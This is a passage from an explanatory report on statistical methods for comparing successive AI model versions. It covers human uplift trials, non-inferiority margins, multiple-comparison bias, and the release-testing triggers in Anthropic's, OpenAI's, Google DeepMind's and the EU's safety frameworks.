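In its description of the trial, Anthropic does not say what the ± figures represent. They are very unlikely to be standard errors, because a standard error of 13 points with nine people implies a standard deviation of 39, close to the largest possible for scores that average 25%. If they are standard deviations, Sonnet 4's 17-point lead over the control group is three standard errors, which is clearly significant. If they are 95% margins, the lead is about two standard errors, which is borderline. The 21-point gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is significant in either case.

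Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 did. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8 and so supports Anthropic's caution. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, just below the limit. If the figures are 95% margins, Sonnet 4's interval extends to about 3, so this trial alone could not have shown that its ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic also relied on other tests.

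A ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. With a control score of 25%, even a perfect plan would give a ratio of 4, so no model could have reached 5.

The trial could separate Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 because the gap was large. With nine people per group and a standard deviation of 13 points, the minimum detectable gain is about 17 points. Comparing Sonnet 4 with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, is much harder. Under Deloitte's updated grading rubric, Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 in an earlier trial, and Sonnet 4 had 1.70. Grading both trials with the same rubric removed one difference, but the participants were still different, and the gap between the ratios is far smaller than their uncertainty.

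Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 did compare users of successive models, although the control group still had only the internet. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write reports on new research methods. Those with a model scored about twice as high as the control group, but users of Opus 4.6 did not score significantly differently from users of the previous version, Opus 4.5. A trial with ten people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so the new version could have been considerably better or worse without producing a significant result.

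A second Opus 4.6 trial, in which experts wrote laboratory protocols, shows the danger of comparing trials run at different times:

| Model | Average score | Critical failures | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 5.6 | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 3 days |

Opus 4.6 appears worse than Opus 4.5, but its users had one day less. On both measures, the more time a model's users had, the better it ranked. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the gaps between models.

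Comparing each model's lead over the control group in its own trial would be better, since both groups in a trial have the same amount of time. But this indirect comparison includes chance errors from four groups instead of two, so matching the precision of a direct comparison takes twice as many people in each group, or four times as many in total. The indirect comparison is also valid only if an extra day helps people with a model as much as people without one.

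An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, has since urged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

### Three groups, or both versions for everyone

A trial can include an internet-only group, a group with the old model and a group with the new one. Suppose their true success rates are 5%, 25% and 30%, and each group has 40 people. The trial has about an 88% chance of showing that the new model is better than internet access alone, but only about a 7% chance of showing that it is better than the old model. Researchers who mainly want to compare the versions should therefore put most participants in the two model groups.

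The small internet-only group is still useful for the same reason as a placebo group in a drug trial. If both AI groups clearly outperform it, the tasks could detect at least a large effect. If all three groups perform equally well, the tasks may have been too easy, too hard or unsuitable for AI help.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, used three groups in a different way. Their study had 527 participants, who planned attacks in four areas of weapons risk, with about 45 people per group in most areas:

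| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Search engine only | Revise the plan with the model |
| Control only | Search engine only | Does not return |
| Treatment only | Plan with the model | Does not return |

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model helped people create a plan by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who had worked without the model on the first day. Combining two groups this way doubles the size of the control group and makes the standard error about 13% smaller. They measured how much the model helped people improve a plan by comparing the crossover group's two versions of the same plan. In at least one area, the two measures changed significantly in opposite directions.

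The second measure cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of extra time, because the control group did not return. People usually improve a plan when they get another day to work on it, with or without AI. Bringing the control group back for a second day without the model would solve this.

Gupta and colleagues counted an effect as material only if both comparisons were significant and both differences were at least 10% of the scale. Only one of the four areas met these criteria. Requiring both comparisons to meet them reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real effect, which is a drawback when the purpose is to rule out a dangerous capability. For example, if each comparison had an independent 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

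Having each participant use both versions, one on each of two tasks of similar difficulty, is often the most efficient way to compare them. Differences in talent then largely cancel, as differences in task difficulty do in a paired comparison of models. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.6, the study needs only a fifth as many people. Detecting the five-point difference in the earlier example would take about 43 people in total instead of 212, although each would do twice as much work.

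Learning between tasks can bias this design. Suppose the new version is two points better, and practice adds six points to everyone's second score. If everyone uses the old version first, the new one will appear eight points better. If half use the new version first, it will appear four points worse in that half, and the average of the two halves will be the correct two points. Researchers should also vary which task goes with which version, in case one task is easier.

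Randomizing the order of the versions does not remove bias if participants learn more from one version than the other. For example, if the true gain is two points, but people learn a method from the new version that adds an extra three points when they later use the old one, the estimated gain falls to half a point. Researchers can remove this bias by comparing the groups on their first tasks alone, but they then lose most of the reduction in sample size that comes from having each person use both versions.

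### What practitioners have learned

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems and solutions known inside developers' teams. Interviewees proposed most of the remedies below, but the interviews do not show how well those remedies work.

A realistic control group gets stronger each year, so small gains can build up unnoticed. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. The interviewees wanted researchers to state exactly which tools the new model replaces and, where possible, to agree on standard sets of tools for control groups so that several studies could use the same reference point.

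Control groups may also cheat. As one interviewee pointed out, patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug themselves, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. Researchers can provide restricted laptops, keep the groups apart and monitor what participants use. After the study, they can also let participants admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Bonuses for success make participants try harder, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

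Participants' skill with AI also affects how much they gain from a model. An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little at first, and perhaps much more after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill during recruitment, balance it between groups and provide training. When comparing versions, they should train people equally on both, because participants who have used the old model for months may know its quirks and get less from the new one.

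A study of today's users also cannot show what people will achieve once they are better at using AI. One interviewee said that safety decisions often depend on what people will achieve then, while studies usually measure what they can achieve now.

The model can change during a study, sometimes without notice. One team found that a public model had begun refusing more requests, although its name hadn't changed. If every participant gets an update at the same time, the groups remain comparable, but the study measures access to a changing product. If only some participants get it, the comparison becomes unfair. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so the results don't describe any single version.

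That was acceptable for a trial of AI in general, but a comparison of two versions needs both to stay fixed. If the control group received the new version halfway through, the measured difference could shrink by about half. The interviewees proposed that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label every change and give researchers secure access to stored copies.

Even with stored copies, researchers can't simply rerun an uplift study when the next model arrives. They have to recruit new people, who will probably be more familiar with AI than the last group, so they also need a new control group. Interviewees suggested sharing libraries of tasks to reduce the cost, using AI agents to find flaws in the tasks before people attempt them, and making use of staged product releases, in which some customers get a new version before others.

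## Deciding what a result shows

Suppose a new version and its predecessor each attempt the same 500 tasks once, and the new version solves five more, so its score is 1 point higher. With the variance from the earlier paired example, the standard error of the difference is 2.03 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +5 points.

This result does not establish an improvement, because the interval includes zero and losses of almost three points. It also does not rule out a 4-point rise, because 4 is inside the interval, and that matters if the tasks measure a dangerous capability.

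### Which test suits which claim

EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency, defines superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence by where the 95% interval has to lie. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests also need a margin, a limit that the tester fixes in advance. Applied to the new version's score minus the old one's, the tests work like this:

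| Test | Where the interval must lie | Claim it suits | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Above 0 | Product claim: the new version is better | Fails |
| Non-inferiority, for a wanted ability | Above −margin | Regression check: the new version is not much worse | Just passes with a 3-point margin |
| Non-inferiority, for a dangerous ability | Below +margin | Safety claim: the capability has not risen much | Fails with a 4-point margin |
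| Equivalence | Between −margin and +margin | A technical change has made no real difference | Fails with a 4-point margin |

Some papers use a 90% interval for non-inferiority and equivalence tests, which doubles the risk of a false pass from 2.5% to 5%.

For a safety claim, the non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a dangerous capability has truly risen by 4 points, this 500-task comparison will show no significant difference about half the time. A non-inferiority test with a 4-point margin would wrongly clear the model only 2.5% of the time, but it would also fail to clear an unchanged model about half the time. Clearing an unchanged model 80% of the time takes about 1,010 tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends 95% power for studies of harmful uplift, because missing a real risk is worse than raising a false alarm.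 With 95% power, the developer would need about 1,700 tasks.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that improved a model on 31 groups of tasks but made it 2.2 points worse on another, more than the 2-point tolerance. One rule blocked the update only if a decline beyond the tolerance was statistically significant. It released the harmful update in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test that every group had to pass released it in 2.6%. With a single group, the first rule released the update in 92.7% of trials. The rate was higher with more groups because the rule corrected for multiple tests, which made each decline less likely to reach significance.

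Checking for regressions in each group separately helps because an average can hide losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that new versions can raise average accuracy while getting worse on individual questions. When every group has to pass, the tester doesn't need to correct for the number of groups, since a harmful update gets through only if the harmed group passes by luck. But a good update has more chances to fail. If it has an independent 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues with small models that recognise handwritten digits, no update passed, not even those that improved average accuracy, because the tests had too few images of each digit.

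An equivalence test suits a change that is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) applied one to a method that speeds up a model by having a smaller model draft its text. With a margin of ±3 points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two did not pass even though the observed difference was exactly zero, which the paper attributes to the interval formula being unreliable near the maximum score.

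A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports significant differences between the two languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10, matching the benchmark's own tolerance for difficulty. With a margin that wide, many real gains between successive model versions would count as no change.

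A non-inferiority or equivalence test is too easy to pass on a saturated benchmark, because if two versions both score 99%, the confidence interval for their difference is narrow and close to zero. The EMA recommends including a placebo group where possible to check a trial's sensitivity, and a model tester can similarly include an older, clearly weaker model. If the test can't distinguish that model from the current one, a pass is weak evidence about the new version.

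### Justifying a margin

The margin should depend on the decision the result will inform, just as the target gain does when a developer plans the size of a test. The same gain in points can matter more at one score than at another. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, notes that one more point of accuracy removes a fifth of the errors if a model is 95% accurate, but matters much less if it is 75% accurate.

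Drug regulators base the margin on what the existing treatment achieves. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US regulator, caps the margin at the existing drug's full effect over placebo, and usually calls for a smaller one so that the new drug keeps enough of the benefit. By the same reasoning, if the current model beat its predecessor by 3 points, a 3-point margin would let the next version lose nearly all of that gain. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a study of compressed coding models, set its margin at 3 points because the smallest gain from a larger model was 5.2 points. Its verdicts held for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

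*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing margins on a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise level rather than choosing round numbers. A noise level is a poor basis for a safety margin, because a noisier test would then permit a larger rise. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the preregistered margin of 2 points is also the smallest difference that its paired comparisons can show. That makes the margin achievable, but a separate argument is still needed that a 2-point loss is acceptable. The EMA rejects margins chosen arbitrarily because a trial can meet them. If no feasible trial can rule out an important difference, the company should say so.

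The example shows why developers have to set the margin before they see the data. The exact interval runs from −2.98 to +4.98, so a developer who had seen it could choose a 3-point margin for regressions and a 5-point margin for dangerous gains, and pass both tests by 0.02 points. *PRISM* (2026) labelled its analysis with a 7-point margin exploratory, even though all five comparisons passed, because a reviewer had suggested the margin after the researchers saw their main results.

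For similar reasons, the EMA rarely accepts a failed superiority trial relabelled as a non-inferiority trial. A developer who fails to show an improvement should not switch to claiming that the new version is "at least as good" as the old one.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data support instead of choosing one. In the example, that margin is about 5 points for a dangerous gain. Publishing this figure lets readers apply their own limits, but the developer still needs its own limit to make a decision. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when the margin depends on the data, though they require a measure of evidence other than the ordinary p-value.

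### Why weak tests exaggerate gains

With a standard error of 2.03 points, an estimate has to be about 4 points or more to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least twice the truth. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign. For the example, their method gives:

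| True gain | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6% | 4.8 points | 9.6 | 24% |
| 1 point | 8% | 4.9 points | 4.9 | 9% |
| 2 points | 17% | 5.0 points | 2.5 | 1% |
| 4 points | 50% | 5.6 points | 1.4 | Almost none |
| 5.7 points | 80% | 6.4 points | 1.1 | Almost none |

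Among statistically significant results, the average estimate hardly changes as the true gain rises from half a point to two points. A reader who sees only a significant 5-point gain from this test therefore learns little about how large the true gain is.

Gelman and Carlin's example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. The difference was significant, but earlier research suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 percentage point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

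The calculation requires a guess, from outside the data, about the true gain. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers would do better to test against a minimum effect and correct their estimates for selection. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools himself because he does not want to summarise results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because the 2014 article firmly recommends the tools. A developer can avoid the guess by publishing the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, here 4 points. Readers who expect gains of about 2 points will then know to discount a significant estimate.

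### How false gains arise

**Many benchmarks.** If the two versions are equally good and the developer compares them on 20 unrelated benchmarks, the chance of at least one significant difference is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The chance of at least one significant difference in favour of the new version is 40%. The simplest protection is to name one main benchmark, or one average, before testing.

To make claims about several benchmarks, the developer can use the Holm correction. With 20 benchmarks, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of making any false claim at or below 5%. However, a true gain that a single test would detect 80% of the time has only about a 41% chance of passing the first threshold, and restoring 80% power takes about 1.9 times as many tasks. In the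 study of compressed models, the non-inferiority test narrowly missed significance for two model sizes after a Holm correction (p = 0.051).

Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims the developer makes, is less strict than Holm's method. With 20 comparisons, the usual procedure finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/20, then accepts every result up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the other 16 are above 0.05. Holm's method accepts one gain, and the false discovery procedure accepts four. The less strict procedure suits an internal list of improvements to investigate, where one false lead does little harm.

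When the purpose is to detect a rise in a dangerous capability, strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using lenient corrections and reporting both raw and corrected p-values. If the developer instead wants to rule out a rise, every capability test should have to pass. Otherwise, with 20 tests, a developer who could choose which one to quote would have 20 chances of a lucky pass.

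Developers save many checkpoints during training and choose one to release. The checkpoint with the highest score has usually benefited from luck, like the top model on a leaderboard. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Testing only that checkpoint for significance does not remove the bias, because developers chose it using the same data.

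Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 independent candidates that all slightly exceeded the permitted loss. At least one passed an uncorrected test, and so could be released, in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. Real checkpoints resemble each other more than these candidates did, so the uncorrected error would usually be smaller.

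A better method is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and test it once on another. The developer can then compare as many checkpoints as it likes without increasing the false-alarm rate of the final test. However, splitting the tasks makes the final test smaller, and holding back half of 500 tasks for it raises the minimum detectable gain from 5.7 points to 8.0. If the chosen checkpoint fails, the developer needs new tasks for the next attempt, because adjusting the model and repeating the test would turn the held-out tasks into another selection set.

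**Stopping when the result looks good.** If a developer tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the tasks and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises to 14%. The estimated gain will also tend to be too high, because the developer is more likely to stop when random variation has inflated it.

A sequential test prevents this with stricter thresholds, as in the two-stage procedure that Wei and colleagues describe. The O'Brien–Fleming method, common in drug trials, makes the threshold very strict at the first check and close to the usual one at the last. With five planned checks, it raises the maximum number of tasks the developer may need by only about 3%. Methods that allow checking at any time require stronger evidence, so one more of Kotawala's MMLU-Pro comparisons had too few questions.

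### Using earlier gains as a prior

A Bayesian analysis combines the new result with a prior, a description of which gains were plausible beforehand. A developer can base the prior on how much its earlier versions gained on the same tasks. Suppose that those gains averaged 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points after subtracting the variance due to measurement noise. The updated estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the measured gain, where each weight is one divided by the squared standard deviation or standard error. For the 1-point result, this gives:

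| | Flat prior (all gains equally plausible) | Prior from earlier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 95% interval | −3.0 to 5.0 | −1.3 to 4.3 |
| Probability of any gain | 69% | 85% |
| Probability of a gain of 4 points or more | 7% | 4% |

The prior also reduces exaggeration. If the measured gain had been 5 points, the estimate would have been 3.5.

Williams recommends a rule based on a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. If at least 95% of the probability lies above, below or inside that region, the analyst concludes that the new version is better, worse or practically equivalent, respectively. Otherwise the comparison is undecided. With a region of 1 point either way and a flat prior, the example gives a 50% probability that the new version is better by more than a point, 34% that the two are practically equivalent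 and 16% that the new version is worse by more than a point. Williams suggests that a Bayesian approach reduces the problem of multiple comparisons, but the flat priors used in the basic tests do little to reduce it because they don't shrink a lucky result on one of 20 benchmarks.

For a safety claim, using a prior from earlier gains can be enough to change the decision. If the developer requires less than a 5% probability of a 4-point rise, the example is undecided under the flat prior, but the model passes under the prior from earlier gains, with the same test results. Yet the test is supposed to catch a version that breaks the earlier pattern. If a new training method produced a true rise of 10 points and the test measured exactly 10, the same prior would reduce the estimate to 5.9 and give an interval from 3.1 to 8.7, which excludes the true value.

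The developer can allow for jumps by adding a second, much wider component to the prior. With a 10% chance that the gain comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate in the jump example rises to about 8.0. For the original 1-point result, the probability of a 4-point rise stays near 4%, so the developer would still clear the model. Gains from only six earlier versions provide little information about the right width for the prior, because the true standard deviation could be from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the calculated value.

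Developers can reasonably use past gains to estimate how much a product has improved, but they should clear a model of a dangerous capability only if the conclusion also holds under a flat prior.

### A decision table fixed before the test

Before running either model, the developer should write down the main benchmark, the margin, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the planned number of checks and the action that follows from each result. With a margin of 4 points, the table could look like this:

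| 95% interval for the gain | Verdict | If the ability is a selling point | If the ability is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, but reaches 4 or more | Gain detected | Claim the gain and publish the interval | Strengthen the safeguards before release |
| Above 0 and below 4 | Gain detected, but 4 points or more ruled out | Claim a small gain | Keep the safeguards and add the rise to the total since the fixed reference |
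| Includes 0 and stays below 4 | Gain of 4 points or more ruled out | Claim no improvement | Keep the safeguards |
| Includes both 0 and 4 | Undecided | Claim no improvement | Run a planned extension, and if the result is still undecided, act as if the capability has risen |

If the interval lies entirely below zero, the ability has declined. This rules out a dangerous gain but may be a reason to keep selling the old version. The second row shows a running total because small rises can add up.

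The default for an undecided result should depend on which mistake is worse. Zhang and colleagues keep the existing model whenever an update fails their test, which is sensible for a product because customers lose only a possible improvement. For a dangerous capability, the default has to be stronger safeguards, because otherwise a developer could avoid them by running a test too small to settle the question.

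The 1-point result falls in the last row. If the estimate stayed at 1 point, about 880 tasks in total would bring the upper limit below 4. But the estimate will probably change. If the true rise is 1 point, the developer needs about 1,800 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a 4-point rise, plus a few more because it has already looked at the results of the first 500.

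## Deciding how much testing a new version needs before release

A full assessment of a new model can take weeks of expert work and may include trials with human participants, but developers often release several versions within months. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. Many developers therefore test some versions fully and compare the others with a version they have already tested. If the comparison shows little change, they apply the earlier conclusions to the new version and skip some of the remaining tests.

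Suppose a developer runs the full assessment only if the new version scores significantly higher than the old one on 100 dangerous tasks. How well this rule works depends on how reliably the comparison detects change. If both versions score near 70% and their results have a correlation of 0.5, a version that has truly gained 5 points will trigger the assessment only about one time in five.

The developer could instead skip the assessment only when a non-inferiority test rules out a 5-point rise. The comparison needs about 660 tasks for an unchanged version to pass that test 80% of the time.

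### Anthropic's triggers from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute and also every three months (Anthropic, 2023). Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given ability, it doubles the effective compute of a training run of the same size. The three-month rule covered improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools.

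Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering the warning at one evaluation, and its effective compute would quadruple before the next. It would then be at two thirds of the dangerous level.

This safety buffer was hard to achieve in practice. In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

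Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, and the company thought the extra time had improved them. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

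Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how the rule worked in detail. A preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains corresponded to at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

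Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good measure of how much fine-tuning and similar work improved a model. The company also described effective compute as a fairly new concept and said it might replace that measure.

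Using the last fully tested model as the baseline protected against small increases adding up to a large one without full testing. If each version had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth version after the baseline would have about five times the baseline's compute and would trigger full testing. If Anthropic had compared each version only with its predecessor, the increase in compute would never have triggered full testing.

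The burden of proof differed between the two stages. In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below a dangerous threshold, or else treat it as having crossed that threshold. In the preliminary assessment, Anthropic could skip further testing unless it found a large enough change. A preliminary test that was too insensitive to detect such a change could therefore prevent a comprehensive assessment.

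Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped both numerical triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.0 also required it to publish a discussion whenever it released a model it judged significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report.

The baseline has since changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and appears to be the latest version, the duty applies when Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all models whose relevant risks it has "publicly analyzed". That analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. Under a separate rule, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated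 research than any model it has publicly analysed.

Anthropic's staff have to judge whether a model meets the "significantly" criterion, because the policy sets no statistical test, score, margin or multiple of compute for it. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy and approves relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

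In 2025, the trigger determined whether Anthropic had to run comprehensive tests, but now it determines whether the company has to publish an analysis between Risk Reports. The Risk Reports must include evaluations of every model they cover, though Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the misalignment assessment runs to nearly 60 pages before a section of about one page on models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2.

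Allowing system cards to update the baseline makes it easier to miss gradual change. Suppose a Risk Report covers one model, and Anthropic then releases two more, each slightly better than the last. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have compared both new models with the one in the Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it can compare the second new model with the first, provided that the first one's system card included an analysis of the relevant risks. The next Risk Report should identify the total change, but it may be up to six months away.

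Anthropic has also used fixed references. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Its current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

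### How OpenAI and Google treat updates

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers and later replaced them with qualitative descriptions. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

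| Developer | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, and every three months | A public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| OpenAI | More than twofold effective compute, or a major breakthrough | A deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

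Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, deployments that need assessment include every frontier model the company plans to release externally, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. An ordinary incremental update is therefore outside the framework unless somebody notices an unexpectedly large gain, and noticing one requires at least some testing.

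OpenAI first runs automated tests on covered models. If the results cross a warning level, or if its safety advisers want more evidence, it can add deeper investigations, such as tests by outside experts. This two-stage process saves money but relies on the automated tests to identify the models that need a closer look.

GPT-4.1 shows why the choice of baseline matters. OpenAI released the model in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI was judging it against the frontier, but it was a large improvement over its predecessor, GPT-4o. It scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o.

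A developer may also keep training a model after testing has begun. For o1, released in December 2024, OpenAI ran its external red teaming and evaluations of dangerous capabilities on a near-final checkpoint. The final model followed formats and instructions better. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied, but it reran many of its standard safety evaluations on the final version.

The Financial Times (April 2025) quoted an unnamed former member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were essentially identical to the released models. Resolving the dispute requires knowing whether the tests OpenAI reran could have detected a difference. Restarting every expensive test after each small change would discourage late fixes, including safety fixes. But a developer who relies on tests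 of an earlier checkpoint should publish its comparison with the final model.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a formal way to rely on an earlier model when releasing a new one. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer judges this separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

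To serve as a reference, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
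3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, it must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark by more than a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks can be quick to run but must be state of the art. Third, the developer must not know of any other difference, including in the safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

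The code lets developers ignore small capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. It also requires them to leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information.

A model that qualifies still needs a risk assessment, but the developer can skip or reduce several parts of it:

- It does not have to have independent evaluators test the model for the risk in question.
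- It does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk.
- If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates to its report that the code otherwise requires for its most capable models.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped.

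The case for the provision is that qualified outside evaluators are scarce. If a company has to hire them again for every minor update, they will have less time for models that bring new risks. Delaying an update can also keep users on a version with a known fault. And the code requires similar or lower scores on every relevant benchmark, so a developer cannot offset a rise in biological capability with a fall in cyber capability.

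The benchmark condition is hard to apply, however, because scores vary by chance. If an unchanged model takes ten independent benchmarks again, the chance that it scores no higher on any of them is only about 1 in 1,000. The developer therefore needs to tolerate some rise in scores. But if it accepts any rise that is not statistically significant, it will miss large gains on small benchmarks.

A non-inferiority test would satisfy both needs if the developer can justify its margin. With 200 paired tasks and the same assumptions as before, the confidence interval for an unchanged model would typically extend about 6 points upward, so the developer could not rule out a 5-point gain. For an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point gain, the developer would need about 4,100 tasks, which is too many for a quick benchmark. Repeated runs or more informative scores could reduce that number, but the code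 does not set a minimum sensitivity.

The provision has two other weaknesses. Models released before July 2025 can serve as references without going through the code's assessment. A model that qualifies through comparison can also apparently become the next reference once it has completed its own assessment and report. A series of models could then each pass with a negligible increase while the total grows, a problem that drug regulators worry about and call biocreep. A developer can prevent this by comparing every update with the last version that outside evaluators tested.

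The third condition for a new model is the strongest safeguard, because it covers differences that no benchmark measures. But it depends on what the developer knows and can reasonably foresee, and the developer makes the initial judgement.

### User tests, staged rollouts and three releases

Developers can also compare versions by watching how people use them before or during a release. In an A/B test, they randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, then compare measures such as ratings or return visits. In a staged rollout, they give the new version to a small share of users first and expand access if nothing goes wrong.

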